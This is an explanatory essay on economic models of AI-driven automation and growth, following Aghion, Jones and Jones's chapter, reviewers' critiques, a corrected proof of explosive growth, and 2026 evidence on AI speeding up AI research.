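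Growth in Baumol's economy slowed toward zero because its slow sector always consisted of the same work, such as teaching and playing music. In this model, automation keeps shrinking the slow sector, and the remaining workers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If automation stopped, growth would slow toward zero here too.

The outcome also occurs only if automation is fairly slow. With these numbers, automating 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year gives 4 percent growth and a capital share of 45 percent. At 7.5 percent of remaining tasks a year, the capital share reaches 100 percent and growth reaches 15 percent. If automation is faster still, effective labor grows faster than saving can supply capital, so capital becomes the scarce input and growth stays at 15 percent. Restrepo worked out this exception, which the chapter mentions in a footnote.

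Aghion and colleagues acknowledged that the steady case has an obvious weakness, because its machines take over more and more tasks but never get better at any of them. In the second simulation, they let A rise by 2 percent a year and chose the pace of automation that would keep the capital share constant for 150 years. That pace has to slow in exactly the right way as fewer tasks remain. They called this a knife-edge condition and gave no reason why an economy would satisfy it.

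In this simulation, growth accelerates for as long as automation continues, even though the capital share stays constant. Output growth equals the growth of A plus β times the growth of capital, so rising automation has the same kind of multiplier as in Zeira's model. When automation stops after year 150, the capital share falls and growth gradually declines toward the 2 percent that A provides.

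In the third simulation, firms alternate between 30 years of automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks and 30 years of automating none. A rises by 0.4 percent a year throughout. Growth and the capital share tend to rise during the active periods and fall during the pauses. Early in a pause, the capital share is still high from earlier automation, but growth has already dropped. "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" notes that the United States had looked rather like this in recent years, but calls the resemblance superficial and says that other parameter values would give very different results.

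Trammell thought this last simulation spoiled a good result, since adding fluctuations to a model unsurprisingly produces fluctuations. He also saw nothing wrong with the steady case, in which the capital share rises for a long time before leveling off, because he believed the actual capital share had risen over the long run too. Capital had risen relative to output over the same period. In a standard model, both can rise together only if capital and labor are easy to substitute for each other, and much other evidence suggests they are not. The steady case explains both increases without easy substitution, since automation raises the capital share while capital accumulates. Trammell regretted that the authors had passed over this explanation to match the Kaldor facts more closely.

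He has a good case. The chapter uses the on-and-off pattern to fit the data and has no theory of why automation would pause for a generation.

Later researchers have tried to explain the pace of automation instead of assuming it, and their results depend on the details of their models, as the chapter warned. Benjamin Jones and X. Liu found in 2024 that better machines can lower the capital share just as fast as new automation raises it, giving balanced growth well before automation is complete. Farboodi and colleagues reached the opposite result with a model in which data from ordinary production improves AI. In their model, when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, automation expands fast enough to overcome Baumol's effect, and the capital share tends to 100 percent.

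### Evidence from industries and robots

If automation has been important, it might show up in the capital shares of individual industries. Aghion and colleagues found in American data that since about 2000 the share had risen across much of the economy, including farming, construction, chemicals, computers, motor vehicles, telecommunications and retail trade. In education, health and government it had been flat or had risen only slightly since 1990, after a large fall between 1950 and 1980 that they could not explain.

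The motor vehicle industry merited a closer look because it bought more than 56 percent of all new industrial robots in 2014. The next largest buyer, computers and electronics, bought less than 12 percent. In transportation equipment, a somewhat broader category for the European countries, the capital share had risen sharply in the United States, France, Germany and Spain but had fallen since 1995 in Italy and Britain. By 2014 it was above 50 percent in the United States and around 20 percent in Britain, a gap too large for robots alone to explain.

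The most direct test compared the number of robots each industry added between 2004 and 2014, relative to its output, with the change in its capital share. There was little correlation. The economists Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels had studied 1993 to 2007 with more formal methods and also found no systematic link between robots and the capital share, although industries that adopted robots became more productive.

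Trammell counted the near-zero correlation in the model's favor, since the model allows automation to raise productivity without raising the capital share. But such a correlation could hardly have contradicted the model, which allows the capital share to rise, fall or stay constant. Industrial robots were also a small part of all capital, and capital shares were changing for other reasons at the same time. Aghion and colleagues listed the growth of very large firms, weaker competition and the decline of unions among these reasons, and warned against drawing conclusions.

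Benzell objected that economists often record everything workers don't receive as the capital share, which includes profits from market power as well as the return on machines. He believed that the profit share had been rising and the share of physical capital falling. That would fit an elasticity below one, but it would make the rising "capital share" poor evidence of automation.

Jones and Tonetti have since tried to measure automation itself. They had an OpenAI research tool list a hundred or more essential tasks for each sector, all of which people could in principle do, and estimate how far each one had been automated by various dates. For American private business as a whole they obtained the following:

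| Year | Share of tasks automated | Capital share |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | 35% |
| 1975 | 55% | 33% |
| 2000 | 72% | 33% |
| 2023 | 81% | 42% |

Between 1950 and 2000 the automated share of tasks more than doubled, but the capital share hardly moved. This fits the chapter's model easily and is very hard to reconcile with Zeira's. The pace of automation was also close to the steady case. The figures imply that firms automated about 1.6 percent of the remaining tasks each year in the first period, 1.9 percent in the second and 1.7 percent in the third. The 30-year pauses in the on-and-off simulation do not appear in these figures, which supports Trammell's objection to that simulation.

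Two other findings agree with the chapter. Jones and Tonetti calculated that since 1950 labor-augmenting productivity has risen 2.3 percent a year while capital-augmenting productivity has fallen 1.0 percent a year, even though machines have improved. The economist Alwyn Young had already found the same pattern in different data. The chapter's model predicts this pattern if automation spreads capital over more and more tasks. The second finding is that the share of income paid to computers rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent, while computing power multiplied. That share should have grown if the elasticity were above one.

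Jones and Tonetti's results on machine improvement count against the steady simulation, in which machines never improve. They argued that a firm normally automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because machines keep getting better and people mostly don't. They estimated that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If firms had been unable to automate anything more after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its subsequent productivity growth, meaning growth beyond what additional capital and labor account for. Machines would have kept improving, but only at tasks that were already cheap.

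These estimates depend heavily on the tool's judgments about tasks, and Jones and Tonetti labeled their numbers preliminary. If the true pace of automation were half what they measured, the minimum lead of machines over people would shrink from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Their finding that capital-augmenting productivity fell is more reliable, because they calculated it from official statistics without using the list of tasks.

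### The fixed saving rate

All three simulations assume that the economy saves a constant fraction of its output, regardless of who earns the income. Benzell considered this the chapter's main omission. He argued that neither of the usual ways of modeling saving justifies a constant saving rate, and that automation could change the rate a great deal.

Benzell's own work uses models in which people save out of their wages while young and spend the money when old. Automation moves income from wages to the return on existing capital, so the young have less to save and the old have more to spend. Investment falls, in some cases so far that later generations end up poorer than they would have been without the new technology. Benzell compared this to Isaac Asimov's novel *The Caves of Steel*, in which society has highly capable robots but stays poor because it invests too little.

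In the worked example of steady automation, growth would still tend to 2 percent a year if the economy saved 10 percent of output instead of 20, because the pace of automation determines long-run growth. But capital would be scarcer, and its owners would receive 70 percent of income instead of 35. Once both economies had settled into steady growth, the one that saved less would have 54 percent lower output at every date and almost 80 percent lower wages. Long-run growth would drop below 2 percent only if saving fell below 7 percent of output.

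The chapter's claim about steady growth therefore still holds at a much lower saving rate, but its reassuring claim about the labor share does not. Automation might not lower saving, however. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) assumes, contrary to Benzell, that people spend most of what they earn from work and save most of what they earn from capital. Under that assumption, automation raises saving by moving income to the owners of capital. That would mean more machines, cheaper automated goods and, with an elasticity below one, a larger share of income for workers than a fixed saving rate implies. The effect on saving depends on who owns the machines and what they do with the income, which the chapter's model leaves out.

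## Automating the production of ideas

In the simulations of goods production, the modeler sets the rate at which technology improves. But people have to discover new technology, so Aghion, Jones and Jones applied their division into tasks to research as well. Their examples of automated tasks from their own work included typing papers, fetching library materials, analyzing data and solving math problems. In other fields, machines already helped to sequence genomes and explore chemical reactions.

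### The idea production function and φ

The simplest idea production function has only two ingredients, the number of researchers S and the existing stock of ideas A:

new ideas per year = S × A^φ

The parameter φ (phi) describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries help researchers, as calculus helped physicists. If it is negative, the easy discoveries run out and each new idea takes more work than the last. If it is zero, the two effects cancel and the number of ideas each researcher finds per year stays constant.

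Economic growth depends on the percentage increase in ideas, so the more useful version divides both sides by A:

growth rate of ideas = S ÷ A^(1−φ)

Even when φ is zero, a constant flow of new ideas adds a shrinking percentage to the growing stock. The next table shows how much research effort is needed to keep the growth rate unchanged after the stock of ideas doubles.

| φ | 1−φ | Effort needed after ideas double |
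|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | The same as before |
| ½ | ½ | 1.4 times as much |
| 0 | 1 | Twice as much |
| −2 | 3 | 8 times as much |

Paul Romer's 1990 model assumed that φ, which measures how much existing ideas help researchers produce new ones, equals one. In that case, a constant number of researchers produces constant growth, and a larger number produces permanently faster growth. Charles Jones pointed out in "R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth" (1995) that the number of American scientists and engineers doing research had risen about fivefold since 1950, while growth had not risen. He concluded that φ must be below one.

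In that case growth can stay constant only if S rises as fast as A^(1−φ), which means

long-run growth of ideas = growth of S ÷ (1−φ).

If the number of researchers grows 3 percent a year and 1−φ is 3, the stock of ideas grows 1 percent a year. Doubling the number of researchers speeds up discovery for a while and leaves the world with more ideas, but growth then returns to its old rate. Researchers cannot make up an ever larger share of the population, so in the very long run growth depends on population growth, unless machines can do research too.

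### How fast ideas get harder to find

In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb estimated how quickly research gets harder. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of an industry or economy divided by the number of researchers behind it. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. In the American economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s while research productivity fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

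These figures give an estimate of φ. In the equation, 1−φ is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which ideas grow. For the whole economy this ratio is about 3.1, which puts φ near −2. For computer chips the ratio is only about 0.2. Research productivity in chips fell quickly, by 6.8 percent a year, but only because chip density was rising so fast, by about 35 percent a year.

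The gap between 3.1 and 0.2 means that nobody can apply the figure for the whole economy to AI research. The estimates also assume that doubling the number of researchers doubles the amount of effective research. If many of them duplicate one another's work, some of the apparent decline comes from crowding, and 1−φ is smaller than estimated.

### Three cases of automated research

Aghion and colleagues next let machines do some of the research tasks. They assumed that goods need only labor and ideas (Y = A × L), so that capital matters only in research. The idea production function becomes

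new ideas per year = A^φ × F(BK, CS),

where B and C depend on the share of tasks automated, as they did for goods. What a single round of automation does to growth depends on how easily one research task can replace another.

**Elasticity below one.** Capital grows faster than the number of researchers, so the tasks that still need people eventually set the pace. Automation concentrates the researchers on fewer tasks, which raises C once. If φ is below one, the economy ends up with more ideas but the same long-run growth rate. (If φ is exactly one, growth rises permanently.)

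Automation that permanently raises the level of ideas, but not their long-run growth rate, can still bring several decades of faster growth, which people would care about a great deal. Suppose ρ is −1, 1−φ is 3, and the number of researchers grows 2 percent a year, so ideas grow 0.67 percent a year. Machines then go from doing half of all research tasks to doing 90 percent, and there is plenty of capital. Effective research effort jumps 25-fold, and the growth of ideas jumps from 0.67 to nearly 17 percent a year. Growth falls back to about 3 percent after ten years and 1 percent after fifty. Ideas end up 2.9 times as plentiful as they would have been.

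In the Cobb-Douglas case, where the elasticity of substitution is exactly one, automation raises long-run growth because a larger part of research now depends on something the economy can accumulate. More ideas lead to more output, which pays for more research machines, which produce more ideas. If researchers and population both grow at rate n, and machines do a share β of research, ideas grow at n/(1−φ−β). The size of the gain depends heavily on φ. With n at 1 percent and 1−φ at 3, raising β from 50 to 90 percent increases growth from 0.40 to only 0.48 percent a year. If φ were zero, growth would rise from 2 to 10 percent.

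If the elasticity of substitution is above one, machines can make up for a shortage of researchers, so capital alone eventually drives discovery. Aghion and colleagues found that growth then explodes "under fairly general conditions", even without automation. Those conditions are less general than they sound, since the closely related example in the chapter requires a positive φ, and the estimate for the whole American economy is around −2. They gave this case as one reason to prefer an elasticity below one, because it makes researchers unnecessary from the start.

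### A fixed number of researchers on ever fewer tasks

Machines are more likely to take over research tasks year after year than in a single round. The chapter's main case therefore assumes that they take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. It also assumes an elasticity below one.

A hypothetical laboratory has 1,000 researchers and 100 equally important tasks, with ten researchers on each. Once machines do 90 of the tasks, each remaining task has 100 researchers. Once machines do 99, all 1,000 researchers work on the last task. The work that limits the laboratory's progress then has a hundred times as many people as before, without any new hiring.

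As with goods, this concentration makes C grow at a steady rate, about 2 percent a year if ρ is −1 and machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year. As long as capital is plentiful, new ideas per year are proportional to A^φ × C × S. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of C × S ÷ A^(1−φ), which stays constant only if the top and bottom grow equally fast. Hence

growth of ideas = (growth of C + growth of S) ÷ (1−φ).

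This is Jones's 1995 result with one extra term for automation. If effective research effort grows 2 percent a year, entirely through automation, and 1−φ is 3, ideas and output per person both grow 0.67 percent a year, and output per person doubles in a little over a century. For output per person to grow 2 percent a year, effective research effort would have to grow 6 percent. With a fixed number of researchers, machines would have to take over 3 percent of the remaining tasks each year, nearly twice the pace that Jones and Tonetti estimated for American business in general.

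The formula also holds only if capital per person grows faster than C. Aghion and colleagues state this condition in a footnote and add that a positive φ is enough to ensure it. But φ is −2 in the example above. In their simple economy, capital cannot outgrow output in the long run, so it would grow at most 0.67 percent a year while effective research labor grew 2 percent. Machines would become the scarce input, and growth would fade toward zero. The example works only if something else, such as automation in the production of goods, raises capital growth above 2 percent a year.

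### The missing explanation of research automation

The chapter assumes that automation proceeds at a steady pace, which Trammell thought left the analysis incomplete. Machines take over research tasks because somebody has invented better machines, so the pace of automation should depend on the pace of discovery. In the chapter it is "simply presented as exogenous", meaning that it comes from outside the model. Trammell added that if automation instead results from technological progress, growth is explosive for some parameter values. The chapter never discusses this possibility, although it follows more directly from the model of research than the explosions the chapter does cover.

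A small change to the example illustrates his point. Assume that ρ is still −1, 1−φ is still 3, and capital is plentiful. If a 1 percent increase in ideas lets machines take over 1 percent of the remaining research tasks, effective research effort rises 2 percent. That is less than the 3 percent needed to keep growth constant, so growth slows. If the same increase in ideas lets machines take over 2 percent of the remaining tasks, effort rises 4 percent and growth keeps accelerating. Nobody has measured how much automation responds to new ideas for research in general, and the chapter's model has no parameter for it.

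Benzell, the other reviewer, thought there might be better ways to put AI into the idea production function. He also wished the chapter had included a small table of existing evidence on ρ, φ and the share of automated tasks. Aghion and the two Joneses replied that they agreed with all the reviewers' points.

### Two other ways for AI to help research

Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern presented "The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation" in Toronto. According to the NBER's summary, they distinguished robots, which mostly automate existing work, from deep learning, which might become a general-purpose "method of invention". The economist Zvi Griliches had used a similar phrase in 1957 about hybrid corn, which gave breeders a way to develop a new variety for each region.

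In "The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation", Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern searched scientific papers and patents for signs that machine learning was changing how research is done. They found that research on applying machine learning had grown in importance since 2009 compared with robotics and older, rule-based AI, and that researchers outside the United States led much of the early increase. They expected scientists to do less routine testing of single hypotheses on small, purpose-built datasets, and to rely more on large datasets and prediction algorithms. They also worried that companies would race to control the most valuable data, and suggested policies to encourage data sharing.

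Their evidence shows that more people were working on machine learning, but it doesn't measure the share of tasks that machines had taken over in other research. The idea of a method of invention also shows a limit of the chapter's model, in which AI can only do tasks that researchers already do. Such a method might let researchers attempt searches that no number of people could have carried out before.

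Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl developed that possibility mathematically in "Finding Needles in Haystacks". They started from Martin Weitzman's view that new ideas are combinations of old ones. Ten ideas can form about a thousand combinations, twenty about a million, and fifty more than a quadrillion. Most are worthless, so the hard part is predicting which ones to try. Machine learning, whose main strength is prediction, could help with this problem, which is important in drug discovery and materials science.

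Their equation has separate parameters for how much existing knowledge one researcher can reach, how quickly complexity and the exhaustion of good combinations slow discovery, and how easily researchers form teams. It includes Jones's 1995 function as a special case. Better AI can give researchers access to more knowledge or help them choose among combinations. AI therefore changes how existing ideas contribute to new ones, which Aghion and colleagues held fixed with a constant φ. The chapter summarizes the result as faster growth along a transition path, a more modest claim than permanently faster growth.

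If Agrawal, McHale and Oettl are right, past estimates of φ may be a poor guide to research with AI, because they come from decades in which people chose which combinations to try.

### How far AI had automated research by late 2026

AI companies are the easiest place to look for automated research, because their researchers work on computers and use their own products. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks studying the AI company Anthropic in the fall of 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR was confident that growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the speedup (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). It thought most of the speedup came from AI helping with the research.

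According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can check little of this because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic redacted to avoid helping competitors.

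In the chapter's terms, METR measured something close to the growth rate of ideas in one field. It did not measure the elasticity between research tasks, the share of tasks that machines do, or φ. It also did not measure A for the whole economy, since better scores on AI benchmarks do not necessarily make hospitals or farms more productive.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) tried to infer AI's contribution from METR's result. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She reasoned that better algorithms are only one source of better models, so algorithmic progress must have sped up by a factor of about two to three. Finding better algorithms takes both research labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, labor must have become four to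 nine times as effective. Ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, so she roughly guessed a factor of ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about twelve.

The calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between labor and computing power, and the result is very sensitive to this assumption. With equal weights and an elasticity of one half, even unlimited labor could only double the pace of discovery if computing power for experiments stayed on its old path. A larger acceleration would be evidence against such a strong bottleneck, but only if computing power had stayed on that path.

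Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that AI probably accounted for less than half of the acceleration, after allowing for growth in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more of this computing power, which is separate from the training compute that METR had ruled out. The disagreement is about how much K and how much effective S went into the research. Until someone outside Anthropic can separate the two, we cannot determine the elasticity from the doubling.

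Evidence on individual tasks is more direct but narrower. Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though colleagues at METR disagreed. Kwa's estimate for output is lower than the increase in code because researchers also do other work. To make this estimate, Kwa had to assume how well more coding can replace other research tasks, which is what ρ measures in the chapter, so the code figures cannot be used to estimate ρ.

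METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoided the problem of counting code. Two METR researchers randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. With the newer model, Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The result compares the effectiveness of research effort with each model on one task. Because the task stayed the same, the result provides no evidence about φ.

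Coding was already the most automated part of AI research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether AI could also design experiments and interpret the results. They gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended research problems. The same AI coding agent carried out everyone's experiments, so differences in programming skill didn't matter. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing time as the best expert on each problem to reach the same score, at about one thirtieth of the cost. This advantage in computing time had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

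The models' final scores, regardless of computing time, doubled about every 15 months throughout, with no such acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model classify 540 of the models' solutions by originality. None contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts'. When the researchers hid the scoring method in half of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

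*TasteVal* mainly provides evidence about β, the share of research tasks that machines can do. Machines now seem to be cheaper than people at designing experiments on clearly defined problems, which meets the chapter's condition for automating a task. The study does not cover choosing which problems are worth solving. If people remain better at that, the remaining researchers could concentrate on it. The study also provides little evidence about φ, because every attempt started from the same point and none built on earlier discoveries.

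Neither study adds up the tasks to estimate β for research as a whole. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reporting on how much AI research is done by AI, which would come closest to measuring it. According to Chan and Huamani, at the time of METR's assessment AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon.

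## Conditions under which growth explodes

As long as people still do some essential tasks, the chapter's models mostly produce steady or moderately faster growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones then gave four examples of what happens when machines do every task, or enough of them. The examples differ in what the machines take over.

### Example 1: machines make all the goods

Suppose that from some date machines can do every task in the production of goods and services. Labor then drops out of the production function and leaves

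Y = A × K.

Economists call this an AK model. Because the machines need no workers, diminishing returns disappear, and twice as many machines make twice as much output. Capital grows at the rate sA − δ, where s is again the saving rate and δ the rate at which capital wears out. If technology improves at rate g,

growth of output = g + sA − δ.

An example economy saves 20 percent of its output, loses 5 percent of its capital a year and gets 0.35 units of output from each unit of capital, close to the American figure. Its technology improves by 2 percent a year. At first, capital grows 2 percent a year and output grows 4 percent. After 35 years technology has doubled, so saving adds 14 percent a year to the capital stock instead of 7, and output grows 11 percent. Growth reaches 25 percent after the second doubling and 53 percent after the third. It keeps rising without limit, which makes this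 a Type I explosion.

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) interpret A in such an economy as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. The stock of machines grows at a constant percentage rate if that number stays fixed, and at an increasing rate if it rises.

The chapter assumes that technology improves at a constant rate, but Trammell pointed out in his review that the explosion doesn't require this. Suppose the number of human researchers is fixed and ideas get steadily harder to find, as in Jones's 1995 model. Technology then improves more and more slowly but never stops improving, so the growth rate of output still rises without limit, though this may take a very long time. If 1−φ is 3 and the economy starts from the figures above, technology takes 117 years to double and about another 930 to double again. Output growth is 4 percent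 at the start, 9 percent after the first doubling and 23 percent after the second.

The fixed saving rate that Benzell criticized also matters here, because people might save less as they get richer. Trammell and Korinek show that under standard assumptions about how people trade present against future consumption, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration. The exception is an economy in which people rapidly become less willing to postpone consumption as their incomes rise. This only partly answers Benzell, because the proof applies to an investor who plans over an unlimited future, whereas the savers in his models are young workers who spend everything in old age.

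### Example 2: machines do all the research

In the second example people still make the goods, so Y = A × L, but machines do all the research:

new ideas per year = K × A^φ.

When the stock of ideas doubles, output doubles, and in time so do capital and research effort. Keeping growth constant requires 2^(1−φ) times as much research effort, which is exactly double when φ is zero. Growth therefore speeds up if φ is above zero and fades if φ is below zero.

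To find out whether the acceleration leads to infinite output at a finite date, the chapter begins with a simpler equation in which ideas take the place of capital:

new ideas per year = A^(1+φ).

Dividing by A shows that ideas grow at the rate A^φ. The equation also implies that the quantity A^(−φ) falls by the same amount, φ, every year. It starts at A₀^(−φ), where A₀ is the initial stock of ideas, so it reaches zero after

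1 / (φ × A₀^φ) years, which is 1 / (φ × initial growth rate).

A becomes infinite when A^(−φ) reaches zero. If φ is 0.5 and ideas initially grow 2 percent a year, this happens in 1/(0.5 × 0.02) = 100 years.

| Year | Growth rate of ideas | Stock of ideas (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1 |
| 50 | 4% | 4 |
| 90 | 20% | 100 |
| 99 | 200% | 10,000 |

A smaller φ delays the date. If φ is 0.1, the same initial growth rate leads to a blow-up after 500 years.

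Capital complicates this because the economy has to build research machines out of saved output, which takes time. The chapter accounts for this delay by multiplying the growth rates of ideas and capital. Without depreciation, and in convenient units, ideas grow at the rate (K/A) × A^φ and capital grows at the rate A/K, so their product is A^φ.

Ideas must eventually grow faster than capital. If both grew at the same rate, the ratio A/K would be constant and so would the growth rate of capital, but the growth rate of ideas would keep rising, contradicting the assumption of equal rates. The product of the two growth rates is A^φ, so the larger one, the growth rate of ideas, must exceed A^(φ/2). Growth at A^(φ/2) follows the simpler equation with φ halved, which still reaches infinity in finite time.

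So the need for capital delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it. If φ is 0.5 and ideas grow 2 percent a year on the path this economy approaches, the explosion is 200 years away instead of 100.

In this example, growth cannot explode if φ is near −2, the estimate for the American economy as a whole. It could explode if all research were as productive as research on computer chips, for which the same method gives a φ of about 0.8.

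### Example 3: machines do enough of both

The third example lets people keep some of the work in both sectors. It uses Cobb-Douglas production. Let machines do a share *a* of the tasks in making goods and a share *b* of the tasks in research, with a fixed number of workers and researchers:

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

new ideas per year = K^b × A^φ, apart from a constant.

A Type II explosion then follows if

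b > (1−a)(1−φ).

If the stock of ideas doubles, capital rises by a factor of 2^(1/(1−a)) once the extra output has been saved and invested in machines. Machines do a share *b* of research, so research effort rises by a factor of 2^(b/(1−a)). Research effort has to rise by a factor of 2^(1−φ) to keep the growth rate constant, so growth accelerates if b/(1−a) is greater than 1−φ.

If 1−φ is 3 and machines do the same share of tasks in both sectors, the threshold is 75 percent. The following figures show the effect of doubling the stock of ideas below and above that threshold.

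| Machines' share of tasks | Capital rises | Research effort rises | Effort needed for constant growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10-fold | 5-fold | 8-fold |
| 75% | 16-fold | 8-fold | 8-fold |
| 80% | 32-fold | 16-fold | 8-fold |

Example 2 is the special case in which machines do none of the goods production and all of the research. The condition then becomes 1 > 1−φ, so φ must be above zero.

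The chapter's condition is more general because it allows the exponent on ideas in the production of goods to differ from one. In its example, machines do half of the tasks in both sectors, φ is one half, and growth explodes if the exponent on ideas is above one half. These values make an explosion look easy to achieve, because a φ of one half is far above the estimate for the whole economy.

The 75 percent threshold isn't comparable to Jones and Tonetti's estimate that American firms had automated 81 percent of their tasks by 2023, because in a Cobb-Douglas economy *a* is also the capital share of income, which they put at 42 percent. With that value and 1−φ equal to 3, *b* would have to exceed 174 percent for growth to explode, which is impossible. Example 3 shows that growth can in principle explode without complete automation, but it assumes an elasticity of one, which Aghion, Jones and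 Jones thought less natural than an elasticity below one. With an elasticity below one, growth explodes only if machines do all the tasks.

### The flawed proof

The doubling argument is a useful shortcut, but it assumes that capital has time to catch up after each improvement in technology, which becomes less true as growth speeds up. A proof has to account for this lag, and the chapter's proof failed at its last step.

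The three economists began as they had in Example 2, by multiplying the growth rates of ideas and capital. They then replaced the resulting expression with a series of smaller and simpler ones, until they had a lower bound on the growth of ideas that contained only powers of A. If the combined exponent were positive, growth would have to keep rising and would blow up. Under the heading "collecting terms", they wrote the exponent as γ−1, where γ (gamma) is

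γ = b / ((1−a)(1−φ)).

The exponents in the previous line add up to *a* + *b* + φ − 2, not γ − 1. A sum of γ − 1 would have worked, because γ is greater than one whenever the condition for an explosion holds. But if *a*, *b* and φ are all one half, γ − 1 is 1, while the sum is −½. The argument therefore shows only that growth stays above a quantity that shrinks toward zero, which growth could do without ever accelerating.

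The mistake appears in the draft that Aghion, Jones and Jones wrote for the Toronto conference, in their working paper a month later, and in the 2019 book. Philip Trammell noticed it and wrote a correct proof. In his annotated copy of the chapter, Charles Jones marked the line "This last step is wrong" and thanked Trammell.

Charles Jones suspected that a shorter proof existed, and he used the problem to test AI models. On December 13, 2025, he gave it to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, and the annotated copy now links to the answer. In *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (2026), Jones called the proof elegant and added, "I wish I'd come up with this myself back in 2017!" His prompt included the condition γ > 1, so the model only had to find the derivation.

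The new proof starts by changing the variables. In the original equations, the growth of capital depends partly on capital itself, and the growth of ideas partly on existing ideas. Replacing K with Q = K^(1−a) and A with P = A^(1−φ) removes both complications. Apart from constants and depreciation,

yearly change in Q = P^n, where n = 1/(1−φ)

yearly change in P = Q^m, where m = b/(1−a).

Each variable now drives only the other. The product m × n, which equals γ, measures the strength of the loop from ideas to capital and back.

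The rest takes only a few lines. Dividing the first equation by the second gives the change in Q for each unit of change in P, which is P^n/Q^m. It follows that Q^(m+1) eventually rises in proportion to P^(n+1). Using this to replace Q in the second equation leaves an equation in P alone:

yearly change in P = constant × P^η, where η = m(n+1)/(m+1).

This has the same form as the simple equation in Example 2, so P becomes infinite at a finite date if η (eta) is greater than one. η is greater than one exactly when m × n is, that is, when b > (1−a)(1−φ). Depreciation doesn't change the result, because it becomes negligible next to investment once growth is fast enough.

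The chapter's result was right, although its proof was not. The correct proof also gives the speed of the explosion, which the doubling argument overstates. If machines do 80 percent of tasks in both sectors and 1−φ is 3, then under the doubling argument the growth rate of ideas would double each time the stock of ideas doubles. But η is 16/15, barely above one. Near the blow-up date, capital lags so far behind that each doubling of ideas raises their growth rate by 15 percent. The explosion is drawn out, but output is growing by roughly 40 percent a year half a century before that date.

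### Full automation of both sectors

When machines make all the goods, *a* is 1, so (1−a)(1−φ) is zero whatever φ is, and any positive *b* meets the condition in Example 3. Full automation of goods and research together therefore always brings a Type II explosion, however fast ideas get harder to find. Trammell thought this could have been the chapter's headline result, but found it "not even quite stated, let alone emphasized".

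φ determines the outcome in Example 2 but stops mattering here because machines now also build machines. If the next doubling of ideas needs eight times as much research effort, the stock of machines will eventually grow eightfold and supply it, even without new ideas. In Example 2, capital comes from output that people make, and it stops growing if ideas do.

The equations confirm this. With both sectors fully automated and no depreciation, capital increases by sAK a year and ideas by K × A^φ. Dividing one by the other shows that capital eventually rises in proportion to A^(2−φ). Putting this back into the equation for ideas gives

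new ideas per year = (s/(2−φ)) × A².

The exponent on A is 2 for every value of φ, so the growth rate of ideas doubles whenever their stock doubles. A lower φ reduces the constant multiplying A², which delays the explosion. When ideas are growing 2 percent a year on this path, the explosion is 50 years away. If φ is −2, output is already growing 10 percent a year at that point.

Trammell wrote that the result holds whatever values the other parameters take, which is slightly too strong. If machines do all the work, they have to produce enough to replace themselves as they wear out. With 20 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation, each unit of capital must produce at least 0.25 units of output a year. The American figure is about 0.35, which is not far above that minimum.

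A more serious limitation is that the result depends on Jones's theory of growth, in which more research effort always brings more ideas. In some rival theories, the pace of discovery has a limit that extra researchers cannot raise, perhaps because experiments have to be done in sequence. Technology then improves at a roughly constant rate even if machines do all the research, and full automation gives only the Type I explosion of Example 1. These theories are the main alternative to the chapter's model. Trammell and Korinek trace them partly to a 1998 book by Howitt and Aghion, who also co-wrote the chapter.

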